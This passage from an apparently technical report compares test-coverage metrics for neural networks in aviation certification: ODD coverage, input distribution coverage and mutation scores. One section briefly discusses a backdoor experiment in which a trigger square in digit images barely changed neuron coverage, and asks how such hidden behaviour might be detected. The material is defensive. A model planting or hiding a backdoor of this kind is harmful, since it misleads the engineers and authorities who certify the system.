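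Finding unintended functions, the second purpose, is harder this way because the list contains only conditions that somebody thought of. In ordinary software, unexecuted code can reveal a forgotten requirement, but a forgotten condition doesn't appear in the chart as untested.

Data can be complete without being representative, and EASA lists both completeness and representativeness among the challenges for its guidance. Suppose fog occurs on 2% of flights, but a test suite divides its images evenly among four kinds of weather, including fog. A network that is right 90% of the time in fog and 99% otherwise would score 96.75% on the suite and 98.82% in service. Developers therefore need one set of tests that covers the conditions and another that reflects how often they occur, or they need to weight the results by those frequencies.

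The studies discussed here don't show whether ODD coverage predicts faults, because they did not compare equal-sized test suites with high and low coverage of stated conditions. They therefore don't show that ODD coverage passes a test that neuron coverage failed. The sign project offers some indirect support, because its engineers traced several failures to conditions with too few training images. The main argument for ODD coverage is that engineers can act on its gaps.

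### Input distribution coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, tried to measure coverage of the input space without a list of conditions. They train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If the rebuilt images are good, the numbers must capture most of the ways in which the training images vary. The measurement works like this:

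1. A separate detector discards test inputs that do not resemble the training data.
2. The VAE turns each remaining input into a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its compressed space.
3. The program ignores dimensions that hardly vary from input to input, and discards inputs that lie outside a region containing a chosen share of the probability, such as 99.99%.
4. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability.
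5. It counts how many combinations of t intervals, each from a different dimension, the tests reach.

Input distribution coverage is then

(combinations reached by at least one test) / (all feasible combinations)

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a collection of small pictures that each show one white shape on a black background. They start with four test images, and the detector discards one because it is entirely black. The VAE uses five dimensions with four intervals each, which makes 20 items to cover when t is 1. The other three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. The VAE can also turn chosen numbers into a picture, and two new pictures made this way cover the remaining nine items. An engineer can at least look at a picture that would fill a gap, which is more helpful than a list of inactive neurons.

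dSprites also allowed a fair test of whether the metric responds to variety, because its makers recorded the shape, size, rotation and position in every image. In one comparison, the suite contained shapes of two sizes and had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised this to 70.9%. Adding about 221,000 more images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Over all the comparisons, the smaller but more varied addition won in 585 of 750. This is much better evidence than most neuron coverage metrics have, since it separates variety from the number of tests.

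The evidence on faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of inputs that a network gets wrong. But they built each suite by adding tests to the previous one, so coverage and the number of errors could only rise or stay the same. This makes a correlation close to 1 almost automatic. The number of images in each suite would have correlated with errors about as strongly.

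*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) tested the metric again, using clusters of similar errors as faults. It again pooled suites of different sizes and found correlations of at least 0.99, both for this metric and for two versions of surprise coverage. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared surprise coverage with the same kind of clusters in suites of equal size, only three of 60 correlations were positive and significant. Differences in suite size therefore probably explain most of the high figures. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew 300 suites at each size, so their data should allow a fixed-size comparison.

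Byun and colleagues tested a similar metric on nine networks for digits, small colour pictures and steering. Test suites built with it resembled the expected inputs more closely than those built with neuron-based metrics, and they found nearly as many failures. They also found that the effectiveness of every criterion depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings. Their metric counts full combinations of intervals, and Dola and colleagues object that there can be on the order of 10⁸¹ of them.

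Counting combinations of only three dimensions at a time keeps the total manageable, but it is still large. For handwritten digits, one VAE had six useful dimensions, each divided into 20 intervals, which gives 160,000 three-way combinations. The full set of 10,000 test images covered 59.3% of them and left about 65,000 gaps. A suite would need at least 8,000 images to reach 100%, because any three dimensions have 8,000 combinations and each image covers only one of them. Nobody could explain that many gaps one by one, and the dimensions may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

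The score also depends on the VAE. The versions that Dola and colleagues tried for CIFAR-10 had between 11 and 63 useful dimensions, so an authority would have to approve the VAE before the percentage would be meaningful.

For certification, the most serious limit is that the metric, like neuron coverage, can only reflect what the training data contain. If the data include no snowy runways, the detector might even discard snowy test images as abnormal. A written ODD that mentions snow avoids this problem. Developers would also have to assess deliberately abnormal tests separately, because the detector is designed to remove such inputs.

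Input distribution coverage could still help find conditions missing from a list. If the training images vary in a way that nobody wrote down, such as glare on the camera lens, the VAE may learn that variation and show that the tests hardly include it. Input distribution coverage is probably best used as a check on the ODD.

Developers could game this metric too. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) reports that a tool called CIT4DNN generates test suites that fully satisfy the criterion. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues designed the tool to find varied and rare failures (*CIT4DNN*, 2024), and it may do that well. But if a program can produce a full score on request, the score is weak evidence of how well the engineers tested the requirements.

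### Mutation scores

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to a network. Developers make altered copies of the network, called mutants, and count how many the tests "kill", meaning that the mutant's answer differs from the original's. This count indicates how thorough the tests are. It also avoids a weakness of neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered when it activates, even if it has no effect on the answer.

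Take the alarm network again, which sounds when both readings exceed 3.5 instead of 5. Tests with readings of (9, 3) and (2, 6) achieve full neuron coverage but miss this fault. Now make five mutants by blocking the output of each neuron in turn:

| Blocked neuron | Effect on the alarm | Killed by the two tests? |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | never sounds | no |
| n₂ | none | impossible to kill |
| n₃ | sounds whenever x exceeds 3.5 | yes, by (9, 3) |
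| n₄ | never sounds | no |
| n₅ | none | impossible to kill |

Without the two harmless mutants, the score is one out of three. The two others that survive reveal a serious gap in the tests, which would pass even if the alarm could never sound. An engineer would go back to the requirement and add a case where the alarm should sound, such as (8, 7), which kills both. The mutation score is now 100%, but the tests still miss the original fault because none has its lower reading between 3.5 and 5. A mutant that moved the limit from 3.5 to 4.5 would have led the engineer to such a test, so the result depends on which mutants the developer makes.

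It also depends on how the developer counts them. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with two mutants of a digit recogniser and four test images, showing a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. The original gets all four right, the first mutant gets the first two wrong, and the second gets all four wrong. Three published formulas give these scores:

- One failing test kills a mutant, so the score is 2/2, or 100%.
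- Each mutant counts once for every digit it gets wrong, so the score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10), or 25%.
- The score is the average share of mutants that each test kills, which is 75%.

The choice had a large effect on the correlation with faults. The version that counts digits, or classes in general, had correlations of 0.98 to 1 across eight combinations of network and data. The version in which one test is enough had correlations of 0.45 to 0.92. The average per test, which doesn't tend to rise as a suite grows, had correlations below 0.1. This is another sign that much of the apparent success came from the number of tests.

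Abbasishahkoo and colleagues proposed using a test suite's score to predict how many faults it would find, rather than using the raw score directly. Their method draws suites from the labelled training data and fits a curve relating score to faults for each network. A mutation score of 80% corresponded to about 20% of the faults on one network and about 80% on another, so no single pass mark could suit both. The typical prediction error was 9 percentage points for mutation scores, compared with 17 for the distance version of surprise coverage and 18 for input distribution coverage.

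They did not try the number of tests as a predictor, which would have been a useful baseline. But input distribution coverage ignores the network, just as a count of tests would, and predictions from mutation scores had half its error. This is some evidence that mutation scores contain information beyond the size of the suite. However, the prediction covers only faults that appear in the training data, so it cannot be used to anticipate failures in conditions that the data leave out.

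Dola and colleagues found a clear case of this problem when they divided the MNIST test digits into those that lean left and those that lean right. The left-leaning digits alone achieved a mutation score of 100%, the same as the full test set, although their input distribution coverage was only 36.3%, compared with 59.3% for the full set. Part of that drop reflects the smaller number of images. But a developer who relied on the mutation score would still not learn that half the range of handwriting was missing.

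Realistic mutants also take a long time to produce. One tool, DeepCrime, has 24 kinds of alteration based on real mistakes made in developing networks, but it has to retrain the network for each mutant. On LeNet-5, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed over 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with a tool that alters the trained network directly. Mutants made by direct alteration may not resemble mistakes that developers make.

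### Unintended behaviour inside the network

The best argument for keeping a structural measure is that the replacements mostly examine inputs and outputs. If training produces an unwanted behaviour that no listed condition triggers, tests may never reveal it. DO-178C uses structural coverage to help with this problem in code.

The objection is right about the hole, but neuron coverage does not reliably fill it. In Usman and colleagues' backdoor experiment, adding images with the white square to the tests hardly changed neuron coverage. The square seems to have activated few neurons that ordinary digits had left inactive, so an engineer who studied the inactive neurons would probably not have found the backdoor. Boundary and k-multisection coverage did rise, but ordinary test images leave so many gaps in those metrics that the important gaps would be hard to pick out.

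Mutation testing helps a little more. If a block of weights matters only when the square is present, mutants of those weights will survive every ordinary test. The developer then knows that the test results do not depend on those weights, but still has to find out what the weights do.

Formal proof can rule out a particular unwanted behaviour for every input in a stated range, as Cheng and colleagues did for their motorway network. Formal proof works best on small networks and on properties that engineers can write down. EASA includes both explaining the model and assuring the learning process in AI assurance, and it acknowledges that people can understand a model's behaviour only to a limited extent. Monitors and redundant networks can limit the harm from behaviour that nobody found.

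Other evidence can therefore largely replace coverage as a check on how thorough the tests are, and ODD coverage can give developers and authorities an agreed point at which to stop testing. Nothing yet adequately replaces coverage for detecting unintended functions in a large network. This is a reason to restrict where such networks may be used, as EASA does for the two most critical levels. Requiring neuron coverage would not make them safe enough for those levels.

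### Required, supplementary or no role

Hardly anyone in the documents discussed here argues that certification should require a neuron-based metric. Usman and colleagues come closest, but they only predicted that structural metrics were more likely than others to enter certification. Gerasimou and colleagues are sympathetic. They start from the coverage rules in DO-178C and in ISO 26262, the corresponding safety standard for road vehicles, and propose importance-driven coverage because the traditional criteria do not work for networks. Authorities could easily enforce a requirement, but they would have to choose a threshold, a way of counting neurons and a pass mark without evidence that any particular choice makes aircraft safer.

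Byun and colleagues support using structural metrics as supplementary evidence, arguing that testing gives more assurance when it combines measures that depend on the implementation with measures that do not. Dola and colleagues also regard the two kinds as complementary, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a target but do not call it useless. A developer could report inactive neurons, investigate those that have a clear explanation, and claim no credit for the coverage percentage. An authority would have to keep this voluntary report from gradually becoming an expected score.

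Others give neuron coverage no role. Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing MC/DC with formal analysis in 2017, and in 2018 Cheng and two co-authors expected little direct benefit from criteria based on a network's structure. Dmitriev and colleagues did not measure the network's coverage in their level C project and relied on a second network and a monitor. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reject existing coverage metrics as a guide to finding faults with natural inputs, though they were not writing about certification. EASA's published summary of the evidence it expects does not mention these metrics, but that does not mean EASA has rejected them.

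For small networks, the evidence best supports keeping coverage metrics as supplementary evidence, since an inactive neuron can lead to a useful question. For large image networks, keeping them in that role differs little from dropping them entirely, because engineers can rarely explain what they find. In both cases, the argument for no longer making the metrics a required objective holds.

### The code around the network

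The case for structural coverage still holds for hand-written code. An aircraft system with a neural network also has code that reads the camera, resizes the image, checks for faulty sensors and decides how to use the network's output. Engineers wrote this code to meet stated requirements, so they can trace an unexecuted line to one of them.

The monitor in the sign classifier is a good example. It accepts an answer only if the two networks agree on the class of sign and their boxes overlap enough. If the programmer writes this as one decision with two conditions, MC/DC needs three tests:

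| Same class | Enough overlap | Answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| false | true | no |
| true | false | no |

Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each condition can change the outcome on its own. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would both fail. DO-178C would require only statement coverage of this code at level C, but at level A it would require the full set of tests. The code that runs the network would also need coverage, and a single image would probably provide most of it.
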